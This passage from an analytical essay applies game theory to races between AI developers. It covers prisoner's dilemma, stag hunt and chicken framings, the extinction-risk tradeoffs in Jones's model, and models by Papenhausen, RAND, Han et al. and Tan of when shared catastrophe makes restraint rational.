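Faster detection can make firms less likely to stop, unless it is very fast. A firm that plans to stop at the same time as its rival may be tempted to keep going until it sees that the rival has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting exposes the firm to disaster for a long time. Faster detection shortens that exposure, which makes waiting more attractive, and if both firms wait, neither stops. A firm gains by stopping first only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow almost immediately.

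Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 that a rival is rational, or a probability of about 8%:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units of time | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever. |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | They always race forever. |
| Less than about 0.56 | They may stop immediately, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited. |

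A government that cut the monitoring delay from three units to one would destroy the only peaceful equilibrium. But the firms in this example are almost sure their rivals are irrational, so the example is a reason to be careful about half-measures when trust is very low, and a weak argument against monitoring in general.

### Harm to outsiders

The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh, who study a related model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), note that firms would find restraint easier if they also counted some of society's losses.

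Some planners in the literature leave out the same losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a planner to measure what competition costs in a race between two parties to build AGI. The planner deploys AGI only if its value is greater than

(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π

where *I* is the investment, π is the chance that deployment goes well, and *D* is the loss to each party if it does not. The loss appears twice because the planner adds up the payoffs of both parties. Nobody else's losses appear at all. Comparing this planner with the race therefore shows what the racers lose by competing, but not what they do to everyone else. To measure the outsider gap, the formula would need to include the losses of the whole world.

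### How much risk a planner would accept

Even a planner who has no rivals and considers everyone's welfare may choose to risk human extinction for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones shows this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using AI brings a 1% chance of killing everyone.

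He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing that value, an expected loss of 6% of annual consumption. It also brings 10% growth, so the planner continues. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to annual consumption. The planner stops when it reaches ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

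How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, there is a ceiling on well-being that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones gets these results:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
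|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The planner with a risk aversion of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction, despite facing no race and judging the danger correctly. If extinction followed, it would be an existential catastrophe without a coordination failure. But if the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, another year of AI costs 12% of annual consumption, more than the 10% growth it brings. The planner then stops immediately at all three levels of risk aversion.

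We can use Jones's figures to estimate the outsider gap. If AI raised profits by 10% a year, the monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* would continue until the hazard reached 10% a year. With consumption growing at the same rate, Jones's planner would refuse to start if the hazard was above about 1.7% a year. The monopolist accepts more risk because it counts only profits, while the planner counts lives. A real developer would probably be more cautious than this monopolist, because its owners and employees would also die.

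Jones also considers a one-time risk that humanity takes when it adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption raises this only to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. But the planner would accept a 29% risk if AI brought 10% growth and also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

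Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the risk a planner accepts. When Jones gives the future more weight, the accepted risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner with infinite consumption accepts a risk of up to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

How much risk the planner accepts therefore depends on the planner's values as well as on the technology. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is especially bad because it ends humanity's future would accept less risk. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which might be better than using it now or giving it up.

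### Limits of the comparison

The rivalry gap and the outsider gap can overlap, as the two remedies for Carlsmith's risk did, so their sizes may depend on which we measure first. In the invented example, removing rivals first lowers the risk from 10% to 4%, and counting everyone's losses then lowers it to 1%. Suppose we instead kept the rivals but made each pay for all the harm it caused, and this alone lowered the risk to 2%. Removing the rivals would then lower it by only one more point, so the rivalry gap would be one point instead of six.

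The comparison also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. A sole developer may take a 4% risk while believing its system is safe. A planner could make the same mistake, even if it were held responsible for everyone's losses. When a danger remains without rivals, we still have to ask whether the developer ignored harm to others, knowingly accepted the risk or failed to see it.

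A monopoly could create its own dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that one company with a decisive lead might turn its economic power into "a world government dictatorship". If permanent, such a dictatorship could also be an existential catastrophe, even if the company's AI worked as intended. Imagining a sole developer helps show where a danger comes from, but a low risk in that imagined case does not by itself justify creating a real monopoly or a single joint AI project.

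Nobody has measured these gaps for real AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It drew on economic theory and studies of other industries, which suggest that firms in highly competitive markets tend to invest too little in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra customer costs little to serve, and products become more useful as more people use them. It also noted that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, which might give it more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. The models cannot show which effect is larger, because their results depend on numbers that researchers chose for illustration, such as Jones's annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

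## Writing down the choices and identifying the game

If rivalry makes a danger worse, we still need to know which game the rivals are playing, because the remedy depends on it. To identify the game:

1. Name the players. They should be the people or organizations that actually make the decision. The United States is a player only if its government controls what American companies build.
2. Name their real options. "Racing" could mean building superintelligence, spending less on safety tests or attacking a rival's data centers.
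3. Rank the four outcomes for each player, counting its share of any common catastrophe.
4. Ask three questions about each player. Would it race if its rival held back (T > R)? Would it race if its rival raced (P > S)? Does it prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P)?

The choice of options can change the game even when the players and the technology stay the same. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy lecturer, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose a country pays 1 to build them and can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. If both countries build them, each pays 1 and takes nothing. The payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

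Launching the weapons is a separate choice. Suppose each country could still retaliate after an attack, but less strongly. If one country strikes alone, it loses 2 to retaliation and the other loses 5. If both strike, each loses 4. With R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5, neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to, which makes this a stag hunt.

### Reading the game from the answers

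Players in a race usually prefer their rival to hold back, whatever they do themselves (R > S and T > P). If that is true and there are no ties, the three answers identify the game:

| Game | T > R? | P > S? | R > P? | What happens | Coordination failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both race. | Yes |
| Deadlock | Yes | Yes | No | Both race. | No |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Yes | Both race or both hold back. | If both race |
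| Chicken | Yes | No | Yes | One races and the other holds back. | Only if both race by misjudging each other |
| Harmony | No | No | Yes | Both hold back. | No |

The third question matters only if the answers to the first two are both yes, because it separates the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. In chicken, the player that races alone gets its favorite outcome, so there is no coordination failure even though the other player is unhappy.

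People often take T > R for granted because AI companies are visibly racing. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has long argued against doing so. In an essay for TIME, she discussed the worry that a more reckless laboratory will take over if a safer one pauses, and questioned the underlying comparison of AI to a classic arms race. Grace (2026) wrote in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

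She compares AI developers to chess champions who play aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing this way does not make the event a chess tournament, because they gain nothing by winning at chess. A company may likewise be racing toward something that would harm it, as the Trojans did when they pulled the wooden horse into their city. If so, T may be lower than R, in which case the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, however hard the companies compete.

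### How the probability of doom changes the game

Papenhausen, who credits Grace with making the point earlier, puts it into a simple model. Two players each decide whether to build superintelligence, and whoever builds it first either controls it or loses control and destroys everyone. The model uses four numbers:

- *W* is the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control.
- *L* is the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI stays under control.
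- *D* is the payoff from doom, which is the same for both players.
- *p* is the probability that the winner loses control.

If neither player builds, nothing happens, so R = 0. If only one builds, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and causes doom with probability *p*. If both build, each has an equal chance of being first. The other three payoffs are therefore:

T = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*

S = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

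P = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when T is above zero. Since *D* is negative, this means that the expected gain (1 − *p*)*W* must be larger than the expected loss *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. Rearranging gives

*p* < *W*/(*W* + |*D*|)

The answer to the second question does not depend on this threshold. When the rival races, a player faces the same probability of doom whether or not the player also races, so *pD* cancels out and P is greater than S as long as winning is better than losing and *p* is below 100%.

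Papenhausen assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good (*L* = −*W*), which makes P equal to *pD*. Since P is below zero, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below the threshold and a stag hunt when *p* is above it.

Take *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, so that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With a 5% chance of doom, the payoffs are:

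- T = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.50
- R = 0
- P = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−9) = −0.45
- S = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−9) = −1.40

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance of doom, T falls to −1.00, P to −1.80 and S to −2.60, while R stays at 0. Each player would now rather hold back if the other did, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

Papenhausen uses the threshold to answer Hunter Ash, who argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back cannot retaliate if its rival builds one successfully, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was well above 50%. But the threshold is as high as 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, building alone is already a bad gamble in this model,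 so a player has reason to hold back even without the threat of retaliation.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

A stag hunt can still end in a race, because holding back is the worst choice if the rival builds. With a 20% chance of doom, racing costs a player 1.00 if the rival holds back (−1.00 instead of 0) and saves it 0.80 if the rival races (−1.80 instead of −2.60). Holding back is therefore better only if the player thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to do the same, since 0.80/(0.80 + 1.00) is about 0.44. In general, with *L* = −*W*, the required probability is

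(1 − *p*)*W*/(*p*|*D*|)

At an 11% chance of doom, just over the threshold, each player would have to be about 90% sure that the other would cooperate, but only 11% sure if the chance of doom were 50%. Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but a small doubt about cheating could still wreck it. Papenhausen says that a treaty in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 468*, similarly takes "trust, but verify" as the lesson of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

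The payoff from losing has no effect on the threshold, but fear of losing can make a race much more likely. Papenhausen quotes a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that a treaty would be unstable because a country months behind might be left behind permanently. Suppose losing is five times as bad as winning is good, so *L* = −5, with *D* still −9 and a 20% chance of doom. Then R = 0, T = −1.00, P = −3.40 and S = −5.80. The game is still a stag hunt, but each player must now be 71% sure that the other will hold back, instead of 44%.

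Katzke and Futerman (2025) also conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage and that rational states put survival first. People use these assumptions to argue that the United States should race to build it, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions imply the race would be self-defeating, because racing would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Their conclusion depends on whether these dangers outweigh the military advantage, just as Papenhausen's depends on *p* and *D*.

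### When mutual racing is more dangerous

Papenhausen's main model uses the same probability of doom whether one player races or both do. Competition might raise that probability, for example by making each player spend less time on testing. Suppose the chance of doom is 5% if one player races and 40% if both do. T and S are the same as before, but P falls to 0.40 × (−9) = −3.60. The game is now chicken, because a player prefers to hold back if its rival races but still prefers to race if its rival holds back.

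If the risk is 20% when one player races and 60% when both do, the game is Harmony, and neither player gains by racing. Racing alone isn't worth the 20% risk, and joining a rival who is already racing is worse than letting the rival win.

Deadlock is possible if losing is not so bad. Suppose a player would be no worse off under a rival's AI than it is today, so *L* = 0, and the chance of doom is 2% however many players race. An equal chance of winning is then worth more than the danger costs, so both players prefer an open race to mutual restraint. The payoffs in all five cases, with *W* = 1 and *D* = −9, are:

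| *L* | Doom if one races | Doom if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −1 | 20% | 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| −1 | 5% | 40% | 0.50 | 0 | −3.60 | −1.40 | Chicken |
| −1 | 20% | 60% | −1.00 | 0 | −5.40 | −2.60 | Harmony |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.18 | Deadlock |

Slightly more danger from mutual racing does not change the game. In the first case, the risk when both race would have to rise from 5% to almost 16% to turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. In the second, it would have to rise from 20% to about 29% to turn the stag hunt into harmony. The deadlock in the last row becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom passes about 5.3%, and a stag hunt when it passes 10%.

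The game also depends on whether the losing player's AI can cause doom. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In the comments on the post, he accepts that harmony becomes possible over a range of probabilities if the loser's AI is dangerous too.

To see how large this range could be, suppose each AI independently has the same chance of destroying everyone, with *L* back at −1. If that chance is 20%, the chance that both AIs are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the combined risk is 36%. P is then −3.24, below S at −2.60, so the game is harmony. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk from each AI is below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and about 11%, and harmony above that. The stag hunt range almost disappears because a second racer adds danger as well as competing to be first.

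### If any builder destroys everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. This is Papenhausen's model with *p* at 100%. It no longer matters who wins, so T, P and S are all −9, while R is 0. One reader of the post described the same game and suggested calling it "Doomsday".

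Papenhausen classes this as harmony, because holding back is never worse than racing and is better if the rival also holds back. But S and P are equal, so the game does not quite meet the usual definition. A player that is certain its rival will build superintelligence expects −9 whatever it does. Mutual racing is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, although any chance that the rival will hold back makes restraint the better choice.

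If there were a 1% chance of keeping control, the game would technically be a stag hunt again, but holding back would be the better choice for each player given only about a 0.1% chance that the other would do the same. In practice, this is a harmony game. It is contradictory to claim both that any builder will destroy everyone and that each developer is better off building, if both claims are about the developers' real interests. Developers could still race because they do not believe the danger is so great.

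### A race to something certain to be built

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk, so a country that holds back still develops the technology. The model assumes that one of the two will build AGI first. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than 50%.

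Both countries also lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the slower country gets there first. Country 1's expected payoffs are:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | R = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country 1: accelerated | T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | P = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Country 2 has the same payoffs with the roles reversed. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra chance times the advantage of being first, but it costs *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

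(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The loss *c* does not affect whether a country should accelerate when its rival already is, because the country suffers that loss either way.

For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings a gain of 0.25 × 8 = 2 before counting the danger. The game depends on whether *c* is more or less than this:

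| *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The model cannot produce deadlock, because both countries always lose *c* by moving from mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. It can produce chicken only if *c* is negative, meaning that acceleration does good on balance. According to the paper's appendix, chicken is also possible if the baseline country is more likely to be first and being second is better, but the formulas contradict this. Under those conditions, acceleration would raise a country's chance of getting the better payoff, so it would still want to accelerate if its rival did.

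The game could be harmony, though, if being second is better than being first (*B* is greater than *A*) and acceleration still makes a country more likely to be first, because no country would then want to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues do not think this describes their main case, but they accept that a second-mover advantage is plausible and could be large, since latecomers may learn from whoever goes first.

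### What counts as holding back

Assuming that AGI is certain to arrive changes what cooperation in a stag hunt would achieve. In Papenhausen's model, successful cooperation means that nobody builds superintelligence, while in the RAND model one country still builds AGI, but more carefully. A treaty to develop AI slowly would therefore need a different payoff table from a treaty not to develop it at all.

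The two assumptions also change which dangers deter a country from racing. In Papenhausen's model, the whole danger of superintelligence counts against building it, because the alternative is not to have it. If someone will build AGI anyway, only the extra danger from speeding up counts against racing.

Abraham and colleagues set the catastrophic danger of the baseline pace at zero, but we can raise it. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 3 under acceleration, as in the stag hunt above, and by 2.5 under baseline development. R falls from 6 to 3.5, while T stays at 5, P at 3 and S at 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again. AGI is now more dangerous overall, but acceleration adds only 0.5 to the danger and still gives a country a better chance of being first.

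Two people who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can still disagree about which game the players are in. One may think that an agreement could stop superintelligence, while the other thinks it would only change when superintelligence arrives and who controls it. More evidence about how AI systems behave would not settle this, because they disagree about what would happen if the players held back.

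### What repetition changes

Countries can change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI. They first suppose that each country chooses one pace and keeps to it throughout. Cooperation can then be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if cautious development earns more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone.

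The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the more the baseline pace must yield per round. In the example with *c* = 1, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone when AGI arrives. If there is a 10% chance of that in each round, the baseline pace must yield at least 0.11 more per round to offset that gain. If the chance is 50%, it must yield at least 1 more.

Cooperation is easier if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both agree to keep to the baseline pace but will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. A country that cheats gets a head start for one round, then faces an ordinary race with a rival that no longer trusts it.

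Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in each round. If the earnings from ordinary AI are the same at either pace, the paper's condition for cooperation simplifies to

*c* > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With *c* = 1 and the same numbers as before, cooperation is stable if *h* is below 50%. If *h* is 10%, a country expects a payoff of 6 from cooperating and 5.2 from cheating. If *h* is 80%, the expected payoff from cheating rises to 6.6, because the race will probably be over before the other country can respond.

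Repetition can therefore make cooperation possible when AGI is still far off, but it helps less as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival fixed, although they say it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If it did, an agreement that relied on future punishment would weaken as AGI got closer.

Punishment also requires each country to find out that the other has cheated. If that takes several rounds, the cheater gets a longer head start. And if everyone knows which round will be the last, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma breaks down. Neither country has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

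### A dilemma under some conditions

The RAND model always assumes that the countries prefer mutual caution. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that whether developers prefer it depends on the values of the model's parameters. In their model, developers race through a series of steps to a large final prize. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast, but each risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The model simulates a population of 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever behavior earns more rather than work out the best strategy.

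When the prize is close and much larger than the rewards along the way, there are three possibilities:

- If the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers do better overall by being unsafe, and most of them are.
- If it is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads.
- If it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they do better by being safe, and safe behavior spreads.

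If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the middle range runs from 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues find a dilemma that calls for regulation only in this range. Below 33%, safety rules would reduce the benefits to the developers, and above 78%, developers would mostly behave safely without them.

These ranges do not match the games exactly. Give a safe developer that wins alone a payoff of 1 per step, and ignore the small rewards along the way. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer earns the prize 1.5 times as fast if it avoids a setback, and a safe developer that faces it gets nothing:

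| Risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 67%, but unsafe behavior keeps spreading up to 78%. Between 67% and 78%, a developer does best by being safe if its rival is safe, but being safe earns less on average than being unsafe if the rival is equally likely to be either. The dilemma that Han and colleagues describe therefore covers two kinds of coordination failure. Assurance that rivals will be safe might be enough to fix the failure in this range, while developers facing a lower risk would need penalties or rewards.

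With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma covers a wider range and the range in which safety spreads disappears, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe. If the prize is very far away, the steady rewards from each step matter more and safe developers tend to do better. Han and colleagues also find cases in which a regulator would have to encourage risk-taking to increase the total benefit.

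The model is less informative about existential risk. In the table, the worst payoff a developer can get is nothing, so a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing the race. Han and colleagues found that their results also held when developers shared the setback, but losing a prize is still very different from human extinction. Their model provides better evidence that competition does not always create a dilemma than of how dangerous AI would have to be to end one.

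### Common faults in payoff tables

An analyst can easily decide what the game is and then choose numbers that produce it. With a 5% chance of doom, Papenhausen's model gives a prisoner's dilemma if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a stag hunt if doom is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers both ratios plausible. One reader objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, or better, and that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent death from old age might badly want it. If winning were exactly as good as doom is bad, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma even with a 20% chance of doom.

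Reporting the threshold is therefore more honest than announcing a single game. An author can say that, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 10%. A critic can then see which number to question, and each player can use its own estimate of the danger.

Two options are often too few. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the case for racing neglects the alternatives. Adding even one option can change the prediction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the single-round version is a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A table listing only racing and holding back would omit that outcome.

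Leaving out a player can be just as misleading. In the stag hunt with a 20% chance of doom, suppose a third developer will build superintelligence if the other two hold back, but would lose a race to either of them. Mutual restraint then gives the two players −2.60 instead of 0, because the third developer still builds it. They prefer mutual racing, which gives them −1.80. The two are effectively in deadlock, and an agreement between them would be useless unless it also stopped the third.

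Players may also be unequal. Suppose that in the first case in Papenhausen's model, where the chance of doom is 5%, one player would win 80% of the time if both raced. Its payoff from mutual racing rises from −0.45 to 0.12, which puts it in deadlock, while the weaker player is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The weaker player would welcome a treaty requiring both to hold back, but the stronger one would refuse unless it got something in return.

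## Whether a larger shared catastrophe stops a race

In models by Papenhausen and by Abraham and colleagues, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the danger is large enough. Other theorists think the size of a disaster does not affect a race already under way. If they are right, warning developers that AI could kill everyone will not slow them down, and an agreement will fail unless it changes the payoffs. Otherwise, an agreement mainly has to assure each side that the other will keep to it.

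The same disagreement came up in October 2026 at an event on recursive self-improvement run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one again. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that some attendees described the decision to start this process as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, while others argued that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong game to model it with.

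### Why a shared disaster can cancel out

David Tan, a finance researcher, makes the case that size does not matter in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players race to deploy AGI. If it works as intended it is worth *V*, and the loser gets a share *k* of that value. As in his planner's formula, π is the chance that deployment goes well, *D* is each player's loss if it does not, and *I* is the cost of the investment. The payoffs are:

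Deploying first: (1 − *k*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: *k*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Going first is better if

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*k*)π)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He then asks when deployment would be worthwhile compared with a payoff of zero, and here the disaster does count:

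*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *k*)π)

Between these two thresholds is what he calls the suicide region, where a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. For example, let *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *k* = 0, so that the loser gets nothing:

| Loss from a disaster (*D*) | Better to go first than second if *V* is above | Worth deploying at all if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
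| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 |

If *D* is 100 and AGI is worth 10, deploying first gives −13 and letting the rival deploy gives −20. The player therefore deploys. A larger *D* widens the suicide region without moving its lower edge. (Tan also prints a minimum *D* for the region to exist, but it does not follow from his thresholds. When the loser gets nothing, any loss above zero is enough.)

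The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still has some effect. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the first threshold rises from 1.25 to 10, because the winner is less likely to get a working AGI.

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike gets a payoff of about zero. The threshold for striking first is then (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with *D*. This is also the threshold for AGI to be worth deploying at all when *k* = 0. The only difference between the standoff and the race is that peace continues if a country waits, whereas if a player in the AGI race waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

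### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes, among other remedies, a penalty that whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pays and the rival does not. The expected penalty appears in only one of the two payoffs, so it does not cancel. With *D* at 100, a penalty of 100 raises the first threshold from 1.25 to 26.25, enough to close the suicide region as he first defines it. A penalty of 200 raises it to 51.25, the point at which a planner who added up both players' losses would deploy. Tan chooses this higher standard and calls it the double liability rule.

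Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over the money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. His formula doesn't quite match this proposal, because in the formula developers pay the penalty only when the AI goes wrong. If a developer without a certificate were sure to lose its money, a bond of 40 would deter it as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

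Tan admits, however, that no company or government could post a bond worth twice the cost of an existential catastrophe, and he expects liability to work best for disasters that people would survive. He argues that a smaller bond would still help, since any penalty raises the threshold.

The other remedy is to give the loser a larger share of the benefits, for example through a windfall clause. To reach the planner's threshold, the loser's share has to be

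*k* = (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

In the example this is about 49%. Smaller shares have little effect. Giving the loser a quarter raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. The winner would also have to keep its promise. Tan assumes that the first country to get AGI could dominate every other country, and a country with that much power could break that promise.

### Which game Tan's players are in

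To see whether the cancellation contradicts the stag hunt, we need a payoff that Tan leaves out of his comparison, the one for neither player deploying. Suppose it is zero for both. Suppose also that if both try to deploy, each has an equal chance of being first and only the first pays *I*. With *D* = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the payoffs are:

| Value of AGI (*V*) | T | R | P | S | Game |
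|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.2 | 0 | −20.1 | −20 | Harmony |
| 10 | −13 | 0 | −16.5 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 11 | 0 | −4.5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 27 | 0 | 3.5 | −20 | Deadlock |

The game changes at 1.25, 26.25 and 51.25, which are Tan's two thresholds and his planner's threshold. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt, a game with two equilibria in which both players cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. The race Tan describes is the worse equilibrium.

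Even with Tan's own payoffs, a larger disaster changes the game. If AGI is worth 40, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in Papenhausen's model. But a larger disaster cannot change a player's best reply to a rival that is certain to deploy. Tan makes this point when he compares his work with the RAND model. He accepts that model's threshold for the period before a race, but describes his own model as one of a race in progress, in which the rival accelerates by default.

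A larger disaster also reduces how much trust the players need. If AGI is worth 10 and *D* is 100, each player should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 21% likely to hold back. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%. Racing is still an equilibrium, but a small doubt about whether the rival will deploy is enough to make holding back the better choice.

This weakens two of Tan's conclusions. He expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, but players in a stag hunt don't need different payoffs to cooperate. He also expects "warning shots" (smaller disasters that reveal the danger) to have little effect unless they lead to liability or prize-sharing. But a warning shot that made both players raise their estimate of *D* could make restraint much easier to agree on, provided each knew the other had done the same.

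The example also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If the loser kept a quarter of the value, the suicide region would still exist, but the trust needed in the example would fall from 21% to 9%.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further than Tan and argues that racing is the only equilibrium, although every player would prefer coordinated restraint. It argues this partly because players see falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster, but see the dangers of the race as distant and uncertain. This explains why a player would race against a racing rival (P > S), but not why it would race against a rival that had stopped (T > R), since it would then be in no danger of falling behind. The paper's conclusion requires T > R, because without it mutual restraint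 is also an equilibrium.

### When a player that pauses can still win

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conclude that a large enough catastrophe can make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each country's own interest. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium. The model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

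- **The capability gap** is how far ahead the frontrunner is. At zero, the two are equal.
- **The winner's advantage** (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
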